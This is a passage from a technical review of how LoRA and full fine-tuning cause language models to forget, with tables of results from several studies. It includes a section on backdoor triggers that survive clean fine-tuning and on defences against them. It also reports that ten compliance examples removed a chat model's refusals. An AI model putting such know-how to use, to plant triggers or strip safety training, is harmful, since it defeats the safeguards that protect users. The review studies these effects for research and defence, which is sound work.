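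The learning rate may explain part of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning in continued pretraining on code. Both used a rate of 0.00001, although LoRA usually works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. An adapter that trains too slowly will learn less and forget less, whatever its rank.

### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model that has barely changed can't have forgotten much, so LoRA and full fine-tuning should be compared when they have learned equally well. Biderman and colleagues did this by plotting the retained score against the new-skill score at every training length, which gave a trade-off curve for each method. The table pairs rank-256 adapters with fully fine-tuned models that had similar new-skill scores. Each cell gives the new-skill score first and the retained score second.

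| Training | LoRA, r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 and 61.7 (20 billion tokens) | 21.8 and 59.9 (4 billion) |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 20.3 and 62.0 (16 billion tokens) | 22.4 and 62.9 (4 billion) |
| Code, instructions | 49.8 and 63.1 (4 passes) | 49.7 and 44.6 (8 passes) |
| Maths, instructions | 62.5 and 59.9 (4 passes) | 64.1 and 59.9 (2 passes) |

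In continued pretraining on code, LoRA retained 7.2 points more than full fine-tuning after 20 billion tokens, but only 1.8 points more when the two were compared at about equal coding skill. Most of the original advantage therefore came from LoRA learning less. In instruction tuning on code, LoRA still retained 18.5 points more at equal skill. In both mathematics settings, full fine-tuning learned slightly more than LoRA and retained at least as much.

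Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seems to offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, while full fine-tuning seems to offer a better one for mathematics. They also thought the patterns varied too much to show a fundamental difference between the methods. The variation may be partly due to how much the new data differs from the original training text. The mathematical web pages consist mostly of ordinary English, and training on them caused the least forgetting.

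They also chose the learning rates for performance on the new skill. For full fine-tuning on code instructions, two other rates reached at least 90% of the best rate's score in a two-pass test. A lower rate might have reduced forgetting with little loss of coding performance, which would narrow the largest gap in the table. Adding weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, left the amount of forgetting from full fine-tuning on code about the same.

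When trained on a broad mixture of conversations, code and science questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly higher retained score after two passes (66.0%) than the adapters (64.9% to 65.3%). After six passes, its score had dropped to 62.1%, below the rank-16 adapter's 65.7%.

Other studies that compare the methods after equal amounts of learning also disagree with each other. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa to similar accuracy on six classification tasks with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and LoRA caused less forgetting on all six. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found no such advantage when Qwen2.5-1.5B learned new knowledge from four sets of questions. Over the four sets, the model learned 549 answers and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with a rank-16 adapter.

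The choice of optimiser can affect forgetting as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Llama-2-7B was trained on mathematics and then tested on common sense. It averaged 57.7% after LoRA with Adam, 56.8% after full fine-tuning with Adam, and 55.4% after full fine-tuning with Muon, a newer optimiser.

### Strong directions that the original matrix lacks

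Scores alone don't explain why a model forgets, so Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for structural differences between the tuned matrices. They found that LoRA often adds intruder dimensions, strong singular directions that resemble none of the original ones. Their method for counting them has five steps:

1. Decompose the original matrix W and the tuned matrix W′ into singular directions.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of W′, usually with k = 10.
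3. Compare each of them with every output direction of W, and note the largest cosine.
4. Count the direction as an intruder if even that largest cosine is below a chosen limit, such as 0.5.
5. Add up the counts over all matrices in the model.

A direction can differ from all the original ones, even though together they span the whole space, because it can be an even mixture of many of them. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with every original direction can be as low as 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

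For example, let W be a 16 × 16 diagonal matrix with entries evenly spaced from 1 to 2, so its singular directions are the 16 coordinate axes. Let v be the unit column vector whose entries are all 0.25. Adding 10vvᵀ to W gives a matrix whose strongest singular direction is almost exactly v. This direction is an intruder because v has a cosine of only 0.25 with each axis. Adding 0.1vvᵀ to W only tilts the original directions slightly and creates no intruder. Both updates have rank one and the same direction, so the different results come only from their strength.

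In RoBERTa, LoRA consistently produced intruders at ranks up to 16. In Llama-2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among a matrix's ten strongest directions. Intruders grew stronger during training, and more training data produced more of them, up to a point.

Multiplying two trained matrices, A and B, may encourage intruders by exaggerating differences between singular values. If A and B each have singular values of 3 and 1 along matching directions, their product has singular values of 9 and 1. When Shuttleworth and colleagues made all of A's singular values equal, froze A and trained only B, far fewer intruders appeared among the strongest directions.

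### Intruders and forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa at several learning rates and measured intruders and forgetting after each pass through the data. The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.971 with forgetting, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. For the Llama models, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. These correlations don't establish that intruders cause forgetting, because a higher learning rate or a longer run makes the update larger, which could increase both.

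They therefore intervened on the tuned matrices directly. In each matrix that had an intruder, they took the strongest one, with strength σ, output direction u and input direction v, and changed the matrix to

W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the new task and in forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on text like the original training data.

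| Model and new task | Rank | λ | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | 0.3 | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

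The first row is the most striking because forgetting fell by a third and the model kept almost all of its new skill. The third and last rows show that the intervention can also noticeably reduce the new skill. When λ was 0.7 or 0.9, accuracy usually changed little and forgetting still fell. Part of the forgetting was therefore interference, but the experiment doesn't show whether the rest is permanent.

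As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues instead weakened an original direction of similar strength, and forgetting rose. Weakening a strong direction therefore doesn't always reduce forgetting. But the control removes part of the original weights, W, while the main intervention mostly removes part of the update, ΔW. Shrinking ΔW in any way moves the model back towards its original state, which could itself reduce forgetting. A stricter control would weaken other parts of the update by the same amount.

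Intruders also can't account for all forgetting. Of the Llama models, which came from Biderman and colleagues, the one that forgot most was fully fine-tuned on code instructions. It had almost no intruders among its ten strongest directions, so the kind of strong new direction that LoRA creates did not cause its forgetting. Among directions with smaller singular values, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders on this dataset.

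### Similar accuracy with different settings

Two adapters of the same rank can reach similar accuracy yet forget very different amounts. In the learning-rate experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues, all models had similar accuracy after five passes over the training data, but those trained at higher learning rates had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

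The choice of α had a similar effect. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 8 at every rank with α = 2r, which keeps the multiplier α/r at 2. With α = 8, high-rank adapters had more intruders, a lower effective rank and much more forgetting. At rank 64, accuracy on the new tasks differed by about half a point or less for three tasks and by 2.6 to 4.7 points for the other three, and α = 8 did better on two of those. Shuttleworth and colleagues call the accuracy equivalent, which at this rank is true only of the first three tasks.

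The α = 8 and α = 2r runs may also have differed in learning rate. In the main experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues held the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024. With α = 2r, this gives a learning rate of 0.0012 at rank 1 and 0.000019 at rank 64. If they followed the same rule for α = 8, the rate was 0.0003 at every rank, which is 16 times the α = 2r rate at rank 64. Under Adam, the earliest updates at rank 64 would then be about the same size in both runs, but A would change 16 times faster with α = 8, which could explain the extra intruders.

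### Training on one task after another

LoRA's advantage disappeared when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. After each task they merged the adapter into the model and started a new one. At the end of each stage they retrained a small output layer for every task and tested the model on all six.

LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA, at every rank, than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks. Each new task added its own intruder dimensions to LoRA's merged matrices, whereas full fine-tuning left the original directions largely in place. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task.

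Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, reports the opposite result for BERT-base on four tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped on average by 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning, but by only 0.6 with a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices. Pandey attributes the difference to freezing weights. In separate tests, forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen.

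However, the LoRA model had learned little that it could forget. Final accuracy, averaged over all four tasks, was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Average accuracy just after learning each task, calculated by adding back the later losses on the first three tasks, was about 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA. Always choosing the most common label would also give roughly 60% on these tasks.

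Both methods in Pandey's experiment used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA. The experiment therefore shows that a weak update causes little forgetting. It doesn't contradict the RoBERTa experiment, in which the models did learn each task.

### How strong an update must be to create an intruder

The 16 × 16 example suggests that an intruder appears only when an update is strong enough. In their preprint *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) propose a formula for calculating the necessary strength from the singular values of the original matrix.

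Start with a square n × n matrix W, whose singular values σᵢ have σ₁ as the largest, and add a rank-one update θuvᵀ of strength θ. The update creates a new leading singular value λ, above σ₁, when λ satisfies

(X − 1/θ)² = ΦᵤΦᵥ

The three terms are sums over the singular directions of W:

- Φᵤ adds up λ/(λ² − σᵢ²) times the squared overlap of u with the i-th output direction.
- Φᵥ does the same for v and the input directions.
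- X adds up σᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²) times the product of the two overlaps.

This equation is exact, but it requires knowing u and v. Xie and Alanwar remove them by assuming that the update points in random directions relative to W:

1. The squared overlaps then average 1/n. Both Φᵤ and Φᵥ become φ(λ) = (1/n) Σ λ/(λ² − σᵢ²).
2. The products of overlaps have random signs and largely cancel, so X becomes zero.
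3. What remains is φ(λ) = 1/θ.
4. The function φ falls steadily as λ rises above σ₁. The equation has a solution only if 1/θ is smaller than the value of φ at the top of the spectrum.

The update must therefore exceed the critical strength θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where z₀ is a point just above σ₁. For a matrix that isn't square, let p be the smaller dimension and c the smaller divided by the larger. The average in φ then runs over p singular values, and the critical strength is

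θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀), where D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

The strongest direction of a trained LoRA update has strength (α/r)σ₁(BA), where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA. Dividing the critical strength by it gives

s* = θ̄ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA))

s* is the factor by which one would have to multiply the trained update for an intruder to appear. If s* is 3, the adapter is well below the threshold. If s* is less than 1, the formula predicts that the adapter already has an intruder in that matrix.

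For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix of independent normal entries with standard deviation 0.02 has a largest singular value of about 2.56, and the threshold θ̄ is half that, 1.28. A rank-one update of strength 2 is weaker than the matrix's strongest direction, but it exceeds the threshold and creates a new leading singular value of about 2.82. If an update with the same Frobenius norm is spread evenly over 16 random directions, each has a strength of 2/√16 = 0.5, which is below the threshold.

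Xie and Alanwar have to choose how far above σ₁ to place z₀ in the formula, because at σ₁ itself φ is infinite and the threshold would be zero. On five of their models, moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changed the threshold by a typical factor of 2.2 to 2.4. Because the threshold depends on this choice, they claim only that the law has no fitted parameters.

### How well the threshold predicts intruders

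Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights. They multiplied each trained update by 25 different factors and recorded the threshold, the first factor at which an intruder appeared. A prediction counted as correct if it was between half and twice the measured threshold. The table compares the formula with two simpler predictions, and its last column shows how well each one ranks an adapter's matrices by threshold.

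| Predicted threshold | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The law | 82.2% | 0.66 |
| The adapter's own median measured threshold | 83% | None |
| The largest singular value of W | 71% | 0.72 |

The law's 82.2% is less impressive beside the second row, where every matrix of an adapter gets the same number. But that number is calculated from the measurements it is supposed to predict, whereas the law needs only the original weights and the strength of the update. The largest singular value, which Shuttleworth and colleagues had suggested with a toy example, is an even simpler predictor. It estimated the threshold less accurately than the law but ranked the matrices slightly better.

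The law set the threshold too high for spectra with a few isolated large singular values. Xie and Alanwar also calculated a version that ignores these values. The geometric mean of the two versions was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. They chose this combination after seeing results from their own adapters, but it was then within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices in six adapters that other people had trained.

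The researchers fixed the main tests and pass marks in their analysis code before running the experiments. They didn't use an external registry, so outsiders can't confirm the timing.

Trained updates usually produced intruders at a lower strength than the law predicts, typically 80% of the predicted value. This is partly because their directions are not random relative to W, and partly because an adapter has several directions, any of which may cross the threshold first.

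### From the threshold to forgetting

Predicting intruders is useful here only if crossing the threshold also leads to forgetting. Xie and Alanwar scaled whole adapters by different factors and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. The second column gives each adapter's median measured threshold.

| Adapter | Threshold | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 | × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, r = 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
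| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, r = 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

The Llama model deteriorated when its trained update was doubled and was useless when it was quadrupled, while the Qwen model was only slightly worse with a quadrupled update. Across 16 adapters, the scaling factor at which perplexity rose to 1.5 times its original value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold. The two agreed less closely in a second set of models, where perplexity sometimes reached that level at half the median threshold or less.

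That correlation could arise even if intruders were harmless. Both quantities are multiples of the trained update, so an adapter with a large update will reach both limits at smaller multiples. Comparing changes of equal size is necessary to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of size.

Xie and Alanwar compared strengthening only the matrices they predicted to be above the threshold with strengthening only those predicted to be below it, adding the same total Frobenius norm in both cases. For a rank-256 adapter on Mistral-7B, the first change raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340 and the second raised it to 39. For Qwen, the increases were 4.20 and 2.69. The ratio between the two increases was similar for Llama, at about 1.5.

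So the location of a change matters as well as its size. The Mistral result exaggerates the usual difference, because a model with a perplexity of 39 is already badly damaged. The two groups of matrices may also differ in other ways, such as how much the model depends on them, so the comparison doesn't prove that intruders caused the extra loss.

In another test, Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates of equal norm to about 24 Qwen matrices and looked for intruders:

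- An update concentrated in one random direction created an intruder in every matrix, at the predicted strength.
- An update spread over 16 random directions needed to be about three times as strong.
- An update along the strongest original directions never created one, whether concentrated or spread out.
- An update along the weaker original directions produced a new leading singular value, but its direction was too similar to the original ones to count as an intruder.

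This confirms that strength, concentration and direction together determine whether an intruder appears. But a model can lose abilities even when no intruder appears. The earlier rank-one change to diag(3, 2, 1) erased its strongest direction without creating an intruder, because the remaining directions were all original.

### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data. They measured each update's spread by its participation ratio, (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴, where the σᵢ are now the singular values of ΔW. Like the effective rank, this equals the number of directions if they all have the same strength. The updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Outside the main original directions, the strongest new direction typically reached only 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama,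 and no matrix crossed the threshold.

The paper attributes this to how full fine-tuning spreads its changes, but the updates must also have been small. The Frobenius norm of a matrix can't exceed its largest singular value times the square root of its participation ratio. If both Qwen figures apply to the same part of the update, that part's norm was at most 0.005 × √385, or about 0.10, times the critical strength. It would have stayed below the threshold even if all of it had gone into a single direction.

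### Where rank comes in

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruders disappeared at high rank, but Xie and Alanwar found that they became more common in Mistral-7B as the rank rose. The table also shows their results when they kept the rank at 256 and lowered the learning rate.

| Rank | Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0002 | 49% |
| 64 | 0.0002 | 66% |
| 256 | 0.0002 | 91% |
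| 256 | 0.0001 | 27% |
| 256 | 0.00005 | 3% |
| 256 | 0.000025 | 0% |

Neither series of experiments varied rank alone, and the difference in how the two studies set the learning rate can explain their disagreement. Both used α = 2r in these experiments, and under Adam the expected size of the earliest updates is proportional to α times the learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues held that product fixed, so the early updates were about the same size at each rank but could spread over more directions at higher ranks. Xie and Alanwar held the learning rate fixed, so the expected size of the early updates was 32 times larger at rank 256 than at rank 8.

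Changing the learning rate at a fixed rank also changed how much the model forgot. With the rank-256 adapter, training at a learning rate of 0.0002 raised Mistral's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 4.71, while training at 0.0001 raised it by 1.12. The adapter trained at the lower rate also solved more of a sample of mathematics problems, 68.8% compared with 64.6%. Xie and Alanwar used their formula to limit α in each matrix, which helped less, reducing the perplexity increase to 1.77. Lowering α by the same average amount in every matrix worked about equally well, so the average reduction mattered more than how it varied between matrices.

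Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, changed the concentration instead, by adding a term to the training loss that rewards a high participation ratio. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. The adapters had r = 896, the highest possible rank for the trained matrices. Lower perplexity is better in both columns.

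| Training | Perplexity on the new data | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA with the added term | 4.53 | 14.65 |
| Full training of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.56 |

Standard LoRA had an effective rank of only 361. Rewarding a wider spread improved both learning and retention without changing the rank limit. Full training still did better than standard LoRA on a sample of code, and Sawada and Goyal ran it only once, so these results don't establish a general ranking of the methods.

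The explanation based on intruders is also open to question. Directions with no close match in the original matrix made up 96% of the update's total strength with standard LoRA and 97% with the added term, yet the second model forgot much less. This is compatible with a strength threshold, because an update can consist almost entirely of new directions without any being strong enough to become a leading direction of the tuned matrix. The added term doesn't depend on the size of the update, but training with it may still have produced a smaller one, so spreading alone may not explain the result.

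The evidence suggests that forgetting under LoRA depends mainly on how large the update is relative to the original weights and how concentrated it is in a few directions. Rank limits the number of directions an update can use, but training determines how the update is spread across them and how large it becomes. Effective rank measures the spread but not the size, which may be why Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it couldn't explain the differences in behaviour.

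## Whether forgotten knowledge has been overwritten

Being able to recover forgotten knowledge from a file of the original weights doesn't show whether the tuned model still contains it. Suppose a company trains an adapter on its letters to customers, and the adapted model can no longer answer chemistry questions. Removing the adapter restores the chemistry answers, but then the model can't write the letters. Merging the adapter into the weights leaves the adapted model's answers unchanged. A company that used full fine-tuning could also recover the chemistry answers by going back to a saved copy of the original model.

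Forgetting therefore counts as interference only if a small intervention on the tuned model restores the old ability and spares the new one. How much a successful repair proves depends on three conditions:

- The repair must not teach the ability afresh. Low rank is no safeguard, since a rank-one edit is enough to insert a new fact.
- It must not simply undo the fine-tuning, so the score on the new task has to appear beside the score on the old one.
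- The old and new abilities must be compatible. If training has taught a model that the Space Needle is in Paris, no repair can restore Seattle and keep Paris.

### Weakening intruder dimensions

The intervention by Shuttleworth and colleagues weakens one strong new direction in each matrix. It involves no training, so it can't teach the old ability through examples. The strength and the two directions of the weakened component all come from the tuned matrix. The original matrix only helps to identify which component to weaken, and that choice carries far too little information to supply the old knowledge.

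In the best case, the repair undid a third of the forgetting while barely reducing performance on the new task, so at least that third was due to interference. Strengthening the intruders made the forgetting worse. The other two thirds could be either kind, because the experiment changed only one component per matrix and other parts of the update may also interfere.

### Brief retraining

Retraining is a riskier repair because the training data may contain the facts the model is supposed to remember. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by using invented people. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people, with six attributes each, such as birthday and employer, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within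 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues retrained saved versions of the model on half of the old questions, for one pass, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for versions from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the version from the end of training. The retraining can't have taught the tested answers, because it didn't include them, and a model that lacked the facts would have scored close to zero. They conclude that the model had mostly lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to this kind of question. They call such losses spurious forgetting.

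This result shows that the weights still held almost all of the old facts, but it doesn't complete the test. Retraining on half of the old task uses a lot of data for a small intervention. The recovery scores also cover only the original people, so the retraining may have harmed what the model had learned about the new ones.

Their more striking example is weaker evidence. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every request in a set of harmful ones. After fine-tuning for ten passes over ten examples that encouraged complete obedience, it refused none. Ten passes over ten examples of refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to replace the original safety training, which typically uses over 100,000. But they might be enough to teach a model to refuse everything, and a test of only harmful requests couldn't distinguish that from restored safety training. Training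 a model that had no safety training on the same ten refusals would help to decide between the explanations.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. Accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during training on other tasks. Here too, the model may have relearned the task from the other tasks' data, because the knowledge in real datasets can overlap.

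### Forgetting that reverses itself

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where old facts returned without any repair. They trained a small transformer on 4,000 invented people in two groups with no answers in common. For example, the first group's birthplaces came from one list of cities and the second group's from another. They then trained the model on 500 new people, whose answers all came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group fell to 53% after 30 steps, climbed back to 93% as the same training continued, and then slowly declined to 75%. The first group never reappeared in the training data and its facts were arbitrary, so the model can't have relearned them.

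Their explanation starts from a single weight matrix that receives an input k for each fact:

k = √c μ + √(1 − c) e

Here μ is a direction that all the facts share, e is a direction specific to one fact, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how similar the inputs are. The effect on the old facts follows in four steps.

1. A training step on a new fact b changes the matrix by −ηδ_b k_bᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
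2. The output for an old fact a therefore moves by −η(k_b·k_a)δ_b.
3. In high dimensions the fact-specific directions are nearly at right angles, so k_b·k_a is close to c for every pair of facts.
4. Averaged over the new facts, every old output moves by about −ηcδ̄, where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b.

All the old outputs therefore shift together. The part of the update that shifts them is a multiple of δ̄μᵀ, which has rank one. The rest consists of terms δ_b e_bᵀ, which can span as many directions as there are new facts.

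A shared shift in scores can stop the model from recalling facts without erasing them. Suppose that for an old question the model gives the correct answer, Paris, a score of 5, Rome 3 and Tokyo 1, and that fine-tuning adds 6 to Tokyo. Tokyo now scores highest, at 7, but Paris still scores above Rome, and subtracting the 6 puts Paris first again. Palit and colleagues saw this pattern in a version of the transformer without MLPs. Recall of the first group of facts fell to 12%, but for 86% of those facts the correct answer still ranked first among the answers on that group's own lists.

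The shift later shrinks because a transformer rescales its internal representations to a fixed size. A large shared shift therefore makes the parts that distinguish one fact from another smaller. Once the model has begun to learn which answer belongs to which new person, reducing the shift lowers the training loss, and the old facts become readable again.

Palit and colleagues then tried to repair OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights, after ordinary fine-tuning on new facts. They did this by removing the strongest singular direction from the update to each of 112 matrices. This direction typically held about 15% of the update's squared norm. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts. The table gives recall in per cent.

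| New facts | Steps | Old facts, tuned | Old facts, repaired | New facts, tuned | New facts, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random rank-one matrix of the same norm left recall of the old facts unchanged, so the direction mattered. In the last row, the repair restored three quarters of the lost recall (24 of 32 points), but the model lost a third of the new facts. Stopping training earlier would have preserved much of this recall. When the unrepaired model had learned 66% of the new facts, it still recalled 72% of the old ones, compared with 79% for the repaired model. The repair itself therefore added about seven points at that level, and 15 points at an earlier stage, with 34% of the new facts learned.

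In the small transformer with MLPs, the same repair came much closer to passing the full test. At the low point, it raised recall of the first group from 54% to 100% and barely affected recall of the new facts. Full fine-tuning can therefore cause interference through one strong direction of ΔW in each matrix, even though it rarely creates an intruder among the strongest directions of W′.

### Book text that instruction tuning suppressed

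Developers often try to stop their chat models from reciting books. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, tested whether the text is still in the weights afterwards. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 500 tokens from a book and compared the next 30 tokens it wrote with the original. Their main score is the number of distinct tokens the two passages share, divided by the number that appear in either. The pretrained version had a median score above 0.4 for five of nine books, and the maximum score of 1 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The instruction-tuned version had low scores on all nine.

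Ma and colleagues then trained a rank-16 adapter on the instruction-tuned version, using 500 or 1,000 passages from 43 other books. Scores for the same five books rose noticeably, to about 0.9 for *Alice*, but recall generally stayed below the pretrained version's.

The adapter didn't learn the text afresh, because its training data contained no passages from the tested books. It did have enough capacity, since at 2 bits per weight an adapter of this size could store about 50 megabytes, hundreds of times the text of *Alice*. The other four books didn't improve. Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied the texts, added two of them after the model's training data ended. The other two are so obscure that the model may never have seen them.

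The model had clearly retained the text. Part of the original drop may even have come from the format of the test, because the pretrained version received plain text to continue, while the instruction-tuned version received it as a chat message. The repair necessarily undid the part of the earlier training that suppressed reciting books, but Ma and colleagues didn't test whether it also made the model a worse assistant in other ways.

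### Planted triggers that survive LoRA

Training a backdoored model on clean data is meant to make it forget the backdoor, but this usually fails with LoRA. Luong and Chen attribute the failure to the size and direction of the update. If they are right, removing the rank limit shouldn't always solve the problem, and enlarging a low-rank update should help.

Results they take from an earlier study support the first prediction. Across 18 combinations of model, task and trigger, the trigger still produced the planted response on 84% to 100% of test inputs after LoRA. After full fine-tuning the rate averaged about 63%, but it was still at least 90% in eight of the 18. A rank limit can't explain why the response survived in those eight, because full fine-tuning doesn't impose one.

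Luong and Chen tested the second prediction by enlarging a trained LoRA update without changing its directions. The planted response persisted at small and moderate multipliers, then dropped sharply at larger ones. At a multiplier of 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell, so enlarging the update is a crude way to remove the planted response.

Luong and Chen also weakened the planted response by changing the training. In four tests, they randomly switched off some of the original weights during training, so that the adapter had to do more of the clean task itself. The planted response then worked 10% to 66% of the time without any enlargement afterwards, compared with 87% to 100% with standard LoRA. The adapter may have learned a larger update as well as a better direction. They varied the rank only for their full method, which combines such training changes with enlargement. That method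 worked well across a broad range of ranks and slightly less well at rank 64.

Standard LoRA updates are weak partly because the model has little left to learn. One backdoored model classified 86% of clean inputs correctly before fine-tuning. Clean data also never contain the trigger, so no training example directly penalises the response to it.

Even when a defence works, the planted response may still be in the weights. Luong and Chen describe how the correct label can come to outscore the attacker's label even if the part of the original weights that favours the attacker is not cancelled. This interference would be useful, but later training might reverse it. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor is gone. Establishing that would take a recovery test like those used for other forgotten abilities.

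### Evidence that would show overwriting

Failed repairs can't prove that knowledge was overwritten. Stronger evidence would show why no repair is possible. Limited capacity could be one reason, because a model that can't hold both the old and the new knowledge must lose some of one to gain the other.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied this with a model of 6 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens. At the 2 to 4 bits per weight they cite, it can store at most about 3 megabytes. They trained it further on Spanish, with a penalty for changing its predictions on text it had generated before this training. A strong penalty protected its English but kept it from learning Spanish well, while a weak penalty did the reverse. A model trained on only 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, although its English was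 weaker to begin with.

In the same study, none of the small models trained from scratch on various mixtures of English and Spanish did well at both languages. Joint training is about the most thorough repair anyone could attempt, so if it can't find weights that handle both, a small change to a tuned model is very unlikely to.

This is the best evidence for overwriting under full fine-tuning, but it has limits. Marek and colleagues measured average loss in each language, which can't identify which facts disappeared. They inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining instead of measuring it, and most of their models had no more than 46 million weights. The argument also covers only forgetting that is unavoidable because the model lacks capacity. In models with spare capacity, the penalty nearly eliminated forgetting. This shows that the forgetting was avoidable, but not whether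 it can be reversed once it has happened.

The slow decline at the end of Palit and colleagues' experiments may be overwriting, even though the models still have spare capacity. Neither removing the shared shift nor training on other old facts undoes it. In their simplest model, they mixed 16 of 128 old facts into the new training data. This raised recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50% at its lowest point, but only from 54% to 62% at the end of training. Palit and colleagues regard this loss as lasting. But both repairs target what the old facts have in common, so a repair aimed at individual facts might recover more.

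A relearning experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could teach the forgotten facts to a fully fine-tuned model and to a similar model that had never known them. If the first learned them no faster than the second, little of the old knowledge could have survived in a usable form. None of these studies reports such a result for a large model. In the closest experiment, Zheng and colleagues found nearly all of the old facts intact.

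## How the training objective changes the rank that is needed

An adapter runs out of capacity only if training gives it more information than it can store. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) provides information with every token of its target text, while reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards provides one score per answer. RL should therefore need much less capacity, and several experiments found that rank one was enough. But capacity can't explain why some RL runs fail at high rank, or why RL causes less forgetting than SFT even when both produce full-rank updates.

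### One bit per answer

Thinking Machines bases its argument on what a model can learn from one episode, which here means writing one answer and receiving a score for it. In GRPO and related methods, known as policy-gradient methods, the update from an episode is a product of two parts:

update = S × advantage

S is the change in the weights that would make the same answer more likely. The advantage is the score minus the group's average, and it determines how far the weights move along S, and whether forwards or backwards.

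1. S depends only on the model's current weights and on the answer it happened to write. It contains no new information about which answers earn a reward.
2. All the new information about the reward therefore comes through the advantage, which is a single number.
3. A number with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits. If an answer is simply right or wrong, that is about one bit.

The true amount is usually smaller. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, each score carries 0.47 bits on average. If it always succeeds or always fails, the scores carry no information.

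Supervised text typically carries about one bit per token, so a 1,000-token solution can supply about 1,000 bits. For answers thousands of tokens long, the company estimates that RL absorbs roughly a thousandth as much information per token as supervised learning.

One of its experiments used about 10,000 competition mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. At one bit per answer, the whole run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, and each can probably store about two bits, so the adapter can hold roughly 6 million bits, nearly 20 times that maximum. By contrast, SFT on a 1,000-token solution to each problem could supply 10 million bits, which is more than the adapter can hold.

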